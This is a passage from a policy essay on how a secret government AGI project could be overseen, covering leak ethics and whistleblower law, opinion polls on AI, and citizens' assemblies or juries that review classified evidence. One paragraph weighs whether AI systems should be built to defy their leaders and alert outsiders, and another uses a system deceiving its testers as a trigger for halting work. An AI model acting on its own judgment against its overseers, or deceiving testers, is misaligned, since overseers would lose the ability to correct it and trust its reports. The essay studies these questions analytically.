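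Sagar would keep leaking illegal, but he thinks an official can be morally justified in breaking the law under five conditions, which Aftergood (2014), in a review of *Secrets and Leaks*, sets out:

- The disclosure reveals an abuse of public authority.
- It rests on clear and convincing evidence.
- It does not threaten public safety out of proportion to its value.
- It is as limited as possible.
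- The leaker makes it openly.

He waives the last condition in cases of gross wrongdoing, such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, because it might keep even well-meaning officials quiet. He calls all this "bitter medicine" because a public that depends on leaks and counterleaks can never be sure which ones to believe.

The journalist Jack Shafer, in *Live and Let Leak* (2014), called Sagar's recommendations too impractical and too restrictive. The evidence condition is demanding, because an insider with one alarming memo may not have a convincing case until a reporter compares it with other documents. Aftergood thinks Sagar gives up on official remedies too soon. Between 1996 and 2012, the classification appeals panel overturned agencies' decisions completely in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly in another 41%. This record is impressive, but people can appeal only over documents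 they know about.

Sagar's first condition, that a leak must expose an abuse of authority, fits AGI badly. Kokotajlo mainly fears that officials will honestly believe a dangerous system is safe. They would not be abusing their authority, so under Sagar's condition an engineer who thought they were wrong would not be justified in leaking. Sagar could extend the condition to grave dangers, but then the engineer would be settling a technical dispute on her own, possibly without all the evidence.

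### Why governments tolerate leaks

Presidents have long denounced leaks, but from 1917, when the Espionage Act was passed, to 2013, the government brought only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media, eight of them under Obama. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, also asked agencies for records of milder punishments for leaking since 1970. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy, State and Treasury departments found none.

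Pozen argues that senior officials tolerate leaks partly because they benefit from them. For example, unnamed officials told reporters about the CIA's drone strikes in Yemen and said that the Yemeni government had consented. If the White House arranged this, as Pozen assumes for the sake of argument, it could win support for the strikes without officially acknowledging them or having to answer requests for records. This works only if readers don't assume that every anonymous story comes from the White House. If prosecutors punished all unauthorized leaks, readers would conclude that the White House had planted the remaining stories. Pozen also thinks that leaks help officials communicate within the government and that they keep the press and Congress from demanding more openness.

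Sagar (2013) replied in *Creaky Leviathan* that informed observers can already identify planted leaks by asking whose interests they serve. Senator John McCain and others, for example, attributed the drone stories to the White House. Sagar thinks the government tolerates unauthorized leaks mainly because stopping them would be difficult and unpopular. If prosecutors routinely subpoenaed American reporters, leakers would go to foreign ones, and any crackdown angers the press and civil liberties groups. Pozen's findings about internal discipline support his explanation over Sagar's, since a reprimand needs no trial and attracts little attention.

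The government has become less tolerant of leaks since this exchange. Pozen had counted the Justice Department's strict limits on subpoenas to journalists as evidence of leniency, but Attorney General Pam Bondi rescinded the department's existing protections in April 2025. In January 2026, FBI agents searched a Washington Post reporter's home during a leak investigation.

Officials would probably be even stricter about leaks from an AGI project, whichever explanation is right. If they tolerate leaks to disguise the information they plant themselves, they have little reason to tolerate any from a project they want to keep unnoticed. If they tolerate leaks because leakers are hard to catch, better surveillance will make them less tolerant.

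### The Pentagon Papers and Snowden

In 1969 Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, began copying a classified history of the Vietnam War, about 7,000 pages long. He offered it to senators, who would not make it public, and then gave it to the New York Times, which published the first excerpts in June 1971. The Pentagon Papers showed that several administrations had misled the public about the war. For instance, Lyndon Johnson's officials had been planning to bomb North Vietnam while he campaigned in 1964 on avoiding a wider war.

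The government told the courts that publishing the Pentagon Papers would gravely damage national security. Erwin Griswold, who argued its case before the Supreme Court, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat from their publication. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked them, had reduced the risk by withholding the volumes on peace negotiations.

The court refused, 6–3, to stop publication, and its decision still makes it very hard for the government to block a news story in advance. Congress passed no law specifically in response. The papers increased public distrust of presidents, which helped lead to the War Powers Resolution in 1973, but American troops kept fighting in Vietnam for more than a year and a half after the first excerpts appeared.

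Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 changed the law more directly. Three months earlier, Senator Ron Wyden had asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, knew the answer was wrong but could not say so without disclosing a secret program. Snowden's documents showed voters that the program existed. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the bulk collection of telephone records. Congress ended the collection the next month and required the government to release at least summaries of the surveillance court's important opinions. But it kept, and later renewed, the law behind another program Snowden revealed, which collects foreigners' communications from American internet companies.

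The harm from Snowden's disclosures is much harder to assess. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee said that he had taken about 1.5 million documents and that most had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. It called the damage tremendous, but most of the evidence is classified. The best public evidence concerns the telephone program. A federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation, so revealing it probably did little harm. Disclosing the documents on foreign intelligence may have done much more.

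Aftergood concluded that Snowden met most of Sagar's conditions, though people disputed whether he had limited the disclosures enough and how much they endangered the public. Aftergood was more troubled that Snowden fled instead of defending his actions in court.

### What the law protects

An American court would not have let Snowden argue in his defense that his leaks benefited the public, because the Espionage Act has no public-interest defense. Pozen notes that violations can bring up to ten years in prison. At Ellsberg's trial in 1973, his lawyer asked him why he had copied the papers, and the judge would not let him answer. The judge later dismissed the charges because of government misconduct, including a burglary of Ellsberg's psychiatrist's office, so no jury reached a verdict.

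Aftergood quotes another federal judge, T. S. Ellis III, who said in 2009 that he did not mind people leaking secrets if they were willing to accept the consequences. That demand is reasonable, but a trial is a poor way for the public to judge a leaker if the jury cannot consider her reasons. She may also have no lawful way to show the public what happened, because officials often classify records of illegal conduct, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers*.

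The law better protects employees who stay within official channels. The table shows what the main existing laws and one proposal would cover.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | How far it would reach a classified AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | Most federal employees, but not those of intelligence agencies | It would cover government scientists at an ordinary department who took secrets to an inspector general and, in some cases, to Congress |
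| Intelligence whistleblower laws, from 1998 onward | Intelligence agencies' employees and, since 2018, their contractors | It would cover reports to inspectors general and the intelligence committees if an intelligence agency ran the project |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | AI company employees whose job includes managing serious risks | Very little: it excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and a state cannot permit anyone to reveal federal secrets |
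| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | AI company employees, and contractors in a later version | It might protect company staff from dismissal, but only for reports to people cleared to receive them |

None of these would protect someone who gave classified material to a reporter.

SB 53 also sets a high bar for the danger an employee reports, which must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The federal bill would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken the law. This matters because many of the dangers AI researchers worry about involve no lawbreaking. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that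 ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover such risks. Kokotajlo had been prepared to give up nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares rather than promise never to criticize the company, which backed down after press coverage.

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee. In June 2026, two of them offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, where it would have a better chance of a vote. Congress does not appear to have enacted either version.

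Two other bills could matter if companies built AGI under contract. One would better protect contractors from retaliation, including when a federal employee orders it. *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the House debated the bill on November 30, 2026, but postponed the vote. The other would let federal whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplined them for breaking a nondisclosure agreement. *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a drastic expansion of such agreements.

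The security clearance is the most serious weakness in whistleblower protections for people in secret work. An agency can end an employee's career by revoking her clearance, and since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, judges have generally refused to review whether the revocation was justified. An intelligence employee who suspects retaliation can appeal to a panel of inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy.

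Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, raised concerns about waste and illegal surveillance with his superiors, investigators and congressional committees after 2001. He later spoke to a reporter, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. The case collapsed and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but he had already lost his career. Snowden cited Drake's treatment as a reason for going to the press.

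### Whether anyone would leak from an AGI project

A large secret program is hard to hide partly because so many people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. If *n* people know it, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 99% for 5,000 people, 26% for 300 and 3% for 30. People would be more likely to leak a shocking secret, so the real figures could be much higher. But leaks are a less reliable check when fewer people know the secret, and Kokotajlo predicts that only a few dozen people would judge a system's safety.

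A small staff also makes leakers easier to identify. When a news site published an NSA report on Russian hacking in 2017, investigators found that only six people had printed it and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. She received a sentence of more than five years. An AGI project could monitor its researchers far more closely, and the AI Futures Project expects the security staff at such a project to want AI's help in identifying possible leakers. The group adds that the White House could help suppress or discredit anyone who spoke out. The public might struggle to know whom to believe, especially if the only other witnesses worked for the project.

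As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will see evidence of wrongdoing, and an AI system that follows its instructions will not leak it. Developers could train systems to report wrongdoing. The AI Futures Project lists, among the questions a project's leaders would face, whether a system should defy them and alert the public or the government if they seemed to have become corrupt. But those same leaders would decide whether the system could report on them. They would also have legitimate reasons to refuse, because a rival could trick such a system into releasing secrets, or the system could misunderstand what it saw.

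Leaks may also come too late. The Pentagon Papers appeared in the newspaper more than a year and a half after Ellsberg copied them, and Congress took two years to respond to Snowden. A leak about AGI could work faster if it led Congress to order an immediate pause. But reporters would need time to check the documents, particularly now that AI can produce convincing forgeries. If AI were speeding up its own development, a delay of even a few weeks could matter.

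Finally, a leaker could give a rival the project's most sensitive secrets. She would be unlikely to release files as large as the weights by accident, but she could easily reveal methods. A memo explaining why a safety test failed might describe how the project trained the system, and an editor might print that description without realizing its value to a foreign laboratory. Foreign spies could also break into the newspaper's computers and read the parts it chose not to print. Someone who copied files as widely as Snowden did could reveal years of research to expose one bad decision.

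### A protected internal channel

A lawful channel inside the project would avoid most of this danger, because an employee could show an investigator everything without taking a document out of the building. But it would have to be more reliable than existing channels. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported through the legal channel that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The intelligence agencies' inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The congressional committees learned of it only because the inspector general told them, and they received the text about two weeks later. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and he fired the inspector general in April 2020.

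In an AGI project, whistleblowers' reports should go directly to auditors who work for Congress and to committee members of both parties, without passing through anyone the president can fire. Congress could protect anyone who reports what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger, even if it involves no crime, and let a court reverse a clearance decision made in retaliation. If the auditors had direct access to the system, they could repeat a disputed test instead of deciding whether to believe an engineer or her manager.

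The law could also require the project to suspend the work concerned within, say, three days if the auditors found a warning credible. The committee would also have to announce that it had received a serious safety warning and what it had done about it, without revealing any methods. The announcement would turn what might otherwise be a deep secret into a shallow one, and voters could ask why work had resumed. An employee with a grudge could cause needless delays, but the auditors could dismiss a weak complaint before any work stopped.

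The committee might still ignore a warning or break the law by keeping quiet about it. Canada's secrecy law offers a possible remedy by allowing some officials who disclose secrets to argue in court that they acted in the public interest. Normally, they can do so only if they first reported the problem internally and to an independent review body and got no response within a reasonable time. The court also considers whether they revealed more than necessary. An American version could protect an engineer who told a reporter that a system had failed its tests, but not one who also published its training methods.

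Even a good reporting channel is useless if nobody who knows about a problem is willing to use it. As AI replaces the project's staff, Congress may need to require that a minimum number of people, including some who do not work for the project, see every important safety result.

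## What the public says about government control and secrecy in AI

Pollsters have asked Americans how fast AI should develop, how much it worries them, who should own it and who should regulate it. None appears to have asked whether the government should build AGI in a classified project. Existing surveys can still help test the claim that citizens would approve of such a project if they knew about it.

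### The general mood

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults on September 24–28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too quick.

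Other pollsters got similar results earlier in the year. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* put the figure at 6 in 10 registered voters in January, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% of adults in February. A May poll cited in YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) put it at 71%.

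Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 38% of a national sample of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival." When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Who controls an AGI project may matter even more to the larger group than whether its systems are safe.

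In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys from 2026 and found that more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively in all of them. The size of the gap depended on the question. Pew offered a middle answer, and 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Roser left out polls of people who had signed up to take surveys, because such samples can be badly biased. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew got 3% from a randomly recruited panel.

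Voters can worry about AI without making it a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### Whether to build powerful AI

Quinnipiac also asked people to choose among four options for what American AI companies should do, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

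The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey that asked more directly about AGI and superintelligence. It published the results in October 2025, the same month it released its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reported that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and about two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if developers built it without proper safeguards. The phrase about safeguards makes it easy to agree, and the institute has an interest in the result because it is campaigning for a ban. It did encourage independent researchers to do more such studies. Quinnipiac, which was not campaigning, also found most people in favor of slowing or stopping, so the sponsor probably does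 not explain the whole result.

But Quinnipiac asked only about companies. Some people who want companies to stop might be happy for the government to continue instead.

### Safety tests and the final say

The questions closest to secrecy come from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). The polling company surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18–19, while the government and Anthropic were in a public dispute over the safety of a new model. The table gives the results.

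| What Verasight asked about | Result | What the question left out |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI companies publish the safety test results of their most powerful systems | 89% support, 11% oppose | Whether the same should apply to the government, and whether publication could help a rival |
| Requiring independent evaluators to review those systems before deployment | 89% support, 12% oppose (rounded) | Whether the evaluators could publish what they found |
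| Letting the federal government block a system's release "if it is found to pose a risk" | 81% support, 19% oppose | Who could block a system the government had built |
| Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes | Government 49%, AI companies 15%, not sure 35% | What role Congress, the courts or the public would have |
| Whom people trusted more to decide whether the disputed model was safe | Government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% | Which part of the government would decide |

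Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans supported publishing test results. But the first three questions did not offer "not sure" as an answer, and many people chose it or something like it when they could. Even if 35% of the sample had no real opinion about publication and all of them answered "support", supporters would still outnumber opponents by 54% to 11%. A bigger weakness is that nobody had to weigh publication against a drawback. Quinnipiac did mention one when it asked about making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were still in favor.

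People prefer the government to the companies, but they don't trust it much either. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the January Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Yet in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026) survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. These answers are compatible because people can want the government to regulate AI while doubting its current ability to do so well.

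### Who should own and run advanced AI

The closest thing to a question about a state project is in a RAND survey of 2,000 adults from March and April 2025. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked about increasingly capable AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The options were the US government, a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, no oversight necessary, and none of the above.

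"None of the above" was the most common answer. Sargent and colleagues treat it as giving no opinion, though some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Among those who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two public-private partnerships. They may not have been rejecting a national project, because Aschenbrenner's joint venture between the government and the laboratories would also be a public-private partnership. A university consortium that published its results would be one too.

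People who were more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to favor government control. Each extra point of concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, went with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", so someone at 10 had nearly four times the odds of someone at 0, other things being equal. An administration that stressed the Chinese threat could probably raise support for a state project, although a correlation in one survey cannot prove this.

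Partial public ownership is popular when it is described as a fund. Verasight asked about a senator's bill to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Half the sample read that the senator was Bernie Sanders, and 64% of them supported the bill, compared with 69% of those who saw no name. That difference could be chance, but the drop among Republicans, from 59% to 48%, is less likely to be. Party positions were reversed in August 2025, when the Trump administration was buying into Intel. The Washington Times (2025) reported a poll in which 83% of Republicans favored government stakes in American companies and 51% of Democrats opposed them. Many people seem to judge public ownership partly by who proposes it.

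Verasight's question also left out the voting shares and company board seats that, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026), the bill would give the government. These are the parts of the bill that matter most for control. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) warns that redistribution polls better in the abstract than in detail.

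One pollster did ask about public "ownership and operation" of AI. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports that far more people supported it than opposed it, but the pollster surveyed only Democratic voters, and the article's author, who favors public ownership, commissioned the poll.

Government compulsion is less popular. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,976 adults taken on February 25, 2026, during an argument over whether Anthropic could limit military uses of its technology. In the poll, 45% opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, and 35% were in favor. A president who used the Defense Production Act to start an AGI project would be relying on such a law.

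### Racing China

Supporters of a national project can point out that most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In RAND's 2025 survey, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults a similar question in June 2026, only 22% said American leadership was not too important or not at all important.

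Competition with China seems less urgent when people compare it with other concerns. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 people said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important in the government's approach to AI. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In Verasight's June poll, 46% were very concerned that humans might be unable to control AI or shut it down, compared with 25% for falling behind China.

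In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a campaign group, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%, after people considered the possibility of China leading the world in AI.

### Indirect evidence on secrecy

Surveys about government surveillance are the closest substitute for questions about a classified project, though not a very good one, because people can dislike being watched and still accept military secrets. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 76% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about how technology affects government surveillance.

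Opinion after Snowden's leaks is more informative because people were judging a program that officials had hidden from them. In July 2013, a month after the first stories, Pew found that 50% approved and 44% disapproved of the government's collection of telephone and internet data to fight terrorism. By January 2014, after many more disclosures, 40% approved and 53% disapproved. Pew asked about the surveillance, not the secrecy, and other events may have contributed to the decline in approval. But the decline suggests that early approval of a secret program may not last once people know more about it.

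### What polls can establish about consent

People often answer survey questions about issues they have never considered. In a 1980 study by the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. Most people know something about AI, but few have probably considered who should command a classified AGI system, so a small change in a poll question's wording could turn majority support for such a system into majority opposition.

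Support for regulation is also different from support for a state project. Someone who wants the government to block dangerous systems may want it to act as a check on their developers, which it could not do independently if it built AGI itself.

Even a well-designed poll with a clear result would measure approval, not authorization. The people in Verasight's sample had no power to decide anything, and they chose from answers that a company had written. Pollsters also cannot ask about a particular secret without revealing it, but they could ask about the rules for secrecy. For example, they could ask half of a random sample whether officials should be allowed to hide failed safety tests, and ask the other half the same question after explaining that publication might help China. If they also offered "not sure" as an answer, the results would show how many people had a view and how much the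 security argument changed people's answers.

Polls are better at refuting an official's claim of public consent than at supporting it. An official who keeps a project secret because the public would surely agree to it is predicting public opinion, and surveys are evidence of whether that prediction is right. Several pollsters found through most of 2026 that majorities thought AI was moving too fast. Large majorities of both parties also wanted companies to publish their safety results. A president could reasonably presume that Americans want to stay ahead of China, but not that they would accept a faster race in which the government hides failed tests from them.

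The official might answer that people would think differently if they had seen the secret intelligence. That is possible, but he could say the same about almost any unpopular policy. He would need to explain which fact would change so many minds, and why he could not describe it to the public even in general terms. Americans already often hear that China is racing to build advanced AI, and most still want to slow down.

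## Whether citizens' assemblies can work around classified details

A mini-public, often called a citizens' assembly, is a group of citizens chosen by lot who study a question for several days, discuss it and make recommendations. Unlike people answering a poll, they have time to think before they answer. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 mini-publics worldwide. If a mini-public could answer the main questions about an AGI project without seeing its secrets, officials could consult informed citizens before the work began and still protect the model's weights.

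### How a mini-public works

Organizers usually write to thousands of randomly chosen people and ask who would take part. They then draw lots among the volunteers, adjusting the odds so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and sometimes politics. Members read briefings that people with opposing views have checked for balance. They question experts and talk in small groups with a facilitator, who tries to stop a few confident speakers from dominating. Finally, the members draft recommendations and vote on them.

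In a deliberative poll, a variant of the citizens' assembly associated with Stanford University, members answer a questionnaire after the discussions instead of drafting proposals. The aim, according to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, is to show what the whole public would think under good conditions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll from October 2025 about a Colorado law on AI systems that help make decisions about people, for example in housing and health care. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Researchers compared their answers with those of control groups of 273 and 67 people to measure the effect of deliberation.

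### What became of assemblies on AI

In November 2025, 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that organizers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, 734 people filled in a questionnaire, and 177 were willing to attend for four days. These volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right, but a weighted draw to select the members corrected some of this. The members heard from experts and two national legislators, chose five issues, and approved 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI users, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The center calls the results a "working basis" for debate, and no public authority appears to have promised to respond to them.

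The same month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if users had to approve actions first. An executive at Cohere, another of the companies, said the results showed the importance of what Cohere was already focusing on. Meta's deputy privacy chief also praised the forum. Neither named any change their company would make.

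In 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, asking what to do about fraudulent advertisements that used AI-made fakes. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, recalls that 447 people deliberated at tables of ten, where an idea went forward only if its proposer convinced the other nine. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements.

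Companies have been less willing to give up control. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and a nonprofit collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard one. But in January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that a small internal team had written with input from the model and a few outside experts. OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised that program, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

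These groups showed that ordinary people can produce usable proposals about AI in a few days, and that sponsors rarely commit to acting on them. None of the groups discussed whether a government should build AGI.

### Which questions need secrets

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that citizens decide what society values and how much risk it will accept, set limits on emergency powers in advance, and judge afterwards whether officials respected those limits. Experts would diagnose technical incidents, because that work is urgent and specialized, and sharing the details could be dangerous. This division suits a secret AGI project because the questions citizens have the strongest claim to decide depend least on classified information.

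| Question | What members would have to know | Need for secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Should the country build AGI? | What experts expect from it, and roughly how far rivals have come | Low, apart from the rivals |
| Who should command it? | How military orders and legal review work now | None |
| Which uses should the law forbid? | What such a system could plausibly do, such as watching every citizen | Very low |
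| How much risk is acceptable? | How experts estimate the risk, and why they disagree | Very low |
| Who should receive the gains? | Forecasts of jobs, wages and profits | None |
| What should trigger a halt? | What kinds of safety tests exist and what failing them means | Low, since the exact questions can stay hidden |
| How capable are the current systems? | Unpublished test results | Often high |
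| How close is a rival? | Intelligence reports, which could expose spies | High |
| Where is the system or its security weak? | Details that an attacker could use | Very high |

The first question is difficult because people who would oppose a project if China were five years behind might support one if China were six months behind. An assembly could deal with this by making conditional recommendations. For example, it might recommend that a failed safety test stop the work for at least six months if no rival is within a year of catching up, and for at least six weeks otherwise. Members would not need to know which condition held. Legislators similarly define murder and set the penalty without knowing who will stand trial.

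### An open assembly that sets principles in advance

An assembly of perhaps 150 people could answer the first six questions before a project started. Since the assembly would use no classified material, anyone could read its briefings and watch recordings of its hearings.

The main weakness of this design is that someone else would have to apply the principles later. If the assembly wanted work to stop whenever a system "deceives" its testers, the project's lawyers might argue that a system didn't deceive its testers if it only guessed what they wanted. Members could reduce this problem by recording their verdicts on hypothetical cases, which Congress could write into law as examples. They could not foresee every case, so it would also help if Congress had to call them back, or draw a new group, every year or when the project claimed that a case fell outside the rules.

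An open assembly could also include people from other countries. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for one that is independent of AI companies and national governments. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that AI development should slow down, but rivals could still race ahead. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, in which every hunter would rather share a stag than catch a hare alone, but settles for the hare if he expects the others to leave. To be assured that others will slow down too, each side needs verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Citizens drawn from many countries might be such a witness. But the United States government would be very unlikely to let them inspect a classified project, and other countries would have less reason to slow down if they could not tell whether the United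 States had.

### An assembly that receives declassified summaries

Officials could give an assembly unclassified summaries of secret evidence, and American courts have long experience with such summaries. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to counter graymail, in which defendants pressured prosecutors to drop a case by threatening to reveal secrets at trial. Under the act, a judge can let the government replace a secret document with a summary, or with an admission of the facts it would tend to prove, if this leaves the defendant substantially as able to mount a defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024), courts have held that a summary must be "evenhanded, worded in a neutral fashion and not tilted" toward the government, though it need not match the original exactly.

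Those summaries are fairly trustworthy because a judge can compare them with the originals. Without such a check, officials can shift the meaning by leaving out a few words. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons programs and a public version of it. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public version left out many of the caveats, which made the agencies sound more certain than they were. An assembly that relied on the public version would have been misled about the strength of the evidence, even if it had deliberated carefully.

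For an AGI project, a judge or congressional auditor could read the classified originals, certify each summary, and publish a note if officials refused a correction. That would be enough for questions like how far behind a rival is, where assembly members need a range and some idea of how confident the analysts are. It would work less well if experts inside the project disagreed about what a test result meant, because a neutral summary of the dispute may give laypeople no way to choose between the two sides.

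### A small jury that sees the secrets

A group of 12 to 24 citizens could instead examine the classified evidence and publish its conclusion. Jurors in American spy trials already do something similar without security clearances, though defense lawyers generally need them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the security rules under the Classified Information Procedures Act do not require jurors to be cleared or investigated, and do not allow interference with a jury's functions. The Federal Judicial Center's *Keeping Government Secrets*, a guide for judges, adds only that judges may caution jurors not to disclose what they learned.

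Judges can show evidence to a jury while hiding it from the public. In the 1986 trial of Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union, the court let jurors hear secret recordings through headphones. Under the "silent witness rule", jurors read a classified document while witnesses refer to its contents in code, for example by calling two countries A and B. The judge in the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer accused of leaking to a New York Times reporter, let jurors but not the public see classified exhibits, according to Courthouse News' *Jurors in CIA Leak Trial to See Secret Evidence*.

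Courts accept this only within limits. In *United States v. Rosen*, a case against two pro-Israel lobbyists, prosecutors wanted to hide much of the evidence from the public in this way. Judge T. S. Ellis III refused in 2007, arguing that open testimony deters perjury and open rulings deter bias, as FAS reported. *AIPAC Court Adopts Silent Witness Rule* (Aftergood, 2007) reports that he later allowed the method for certain recordings. By then he had set a test for its use, which required the government to show an overriding reason for secrecy, close no more of the trial than necessary, have no reasonable alternative, and leave the defendants substantially as able to defend themselves as in an open trial. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009.

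Members of an AGI jury should also be exempt from security clearances, because otherwise the president's staff could remove anyone they expected to be critical. Drawing lots among people who already have clearances would not solve this, because most jurors would then be soldiers, officials and contractors.

An AGI jury should also hear from two opposing sides, as a trial jury does. Trial jurors can judge unfamiliar evidence partly because a defense lawyer challenges it in front of them. The Federal Judicial Center cites an appeals court ruling that a trial judge was wrong to let a jury see classified information that the defendant could not. To avoid hearing only from the project, an AGI jury would need an advocate with a security clearance, technical staff and full access to the test results to argue for stopping the work.

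Courts can also penalize secrecy. If the government will not disclose evidence that a fair trial requires, the judge ordinarily dismisses the charges. In one case, where the defense could not see some of the evidence about Israeli witnesses, the judge drew inferences against the government. Congress could likewise require a citizens' jury to assume that an AGI system failed any test whose result the project withheld from the jury.

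Unlike a trial jury, which decides what one person did, an AGI jury might have to predict what a new kind of system will do. Its members would also be a more attractive target for foreign spies, and they would have no career at stake if they revealed secrets. To reduce these security risks, officials could keep the jurors' names secret, have them work inside a guarded building and show them no weights or training methods.

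A small group also represents the public poorly. If 10% of citizens hold some view, the chance that a randomly chosen jury of 12 includes none of them is 0.9¹², or about 28%. For an assembly of 100, it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.01%. A cleared jury is therefore a bad choice for deciding how much risk the country should accept. It is better suited to narrower questions. For example, an open assembly could propose conditions for a halt, Congress could enact them, and the jury could judge whether any have been met. The jury could publish a yes or no for each condition, along with the vote count, without revealing how the system works.

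### Who chooses the briefing

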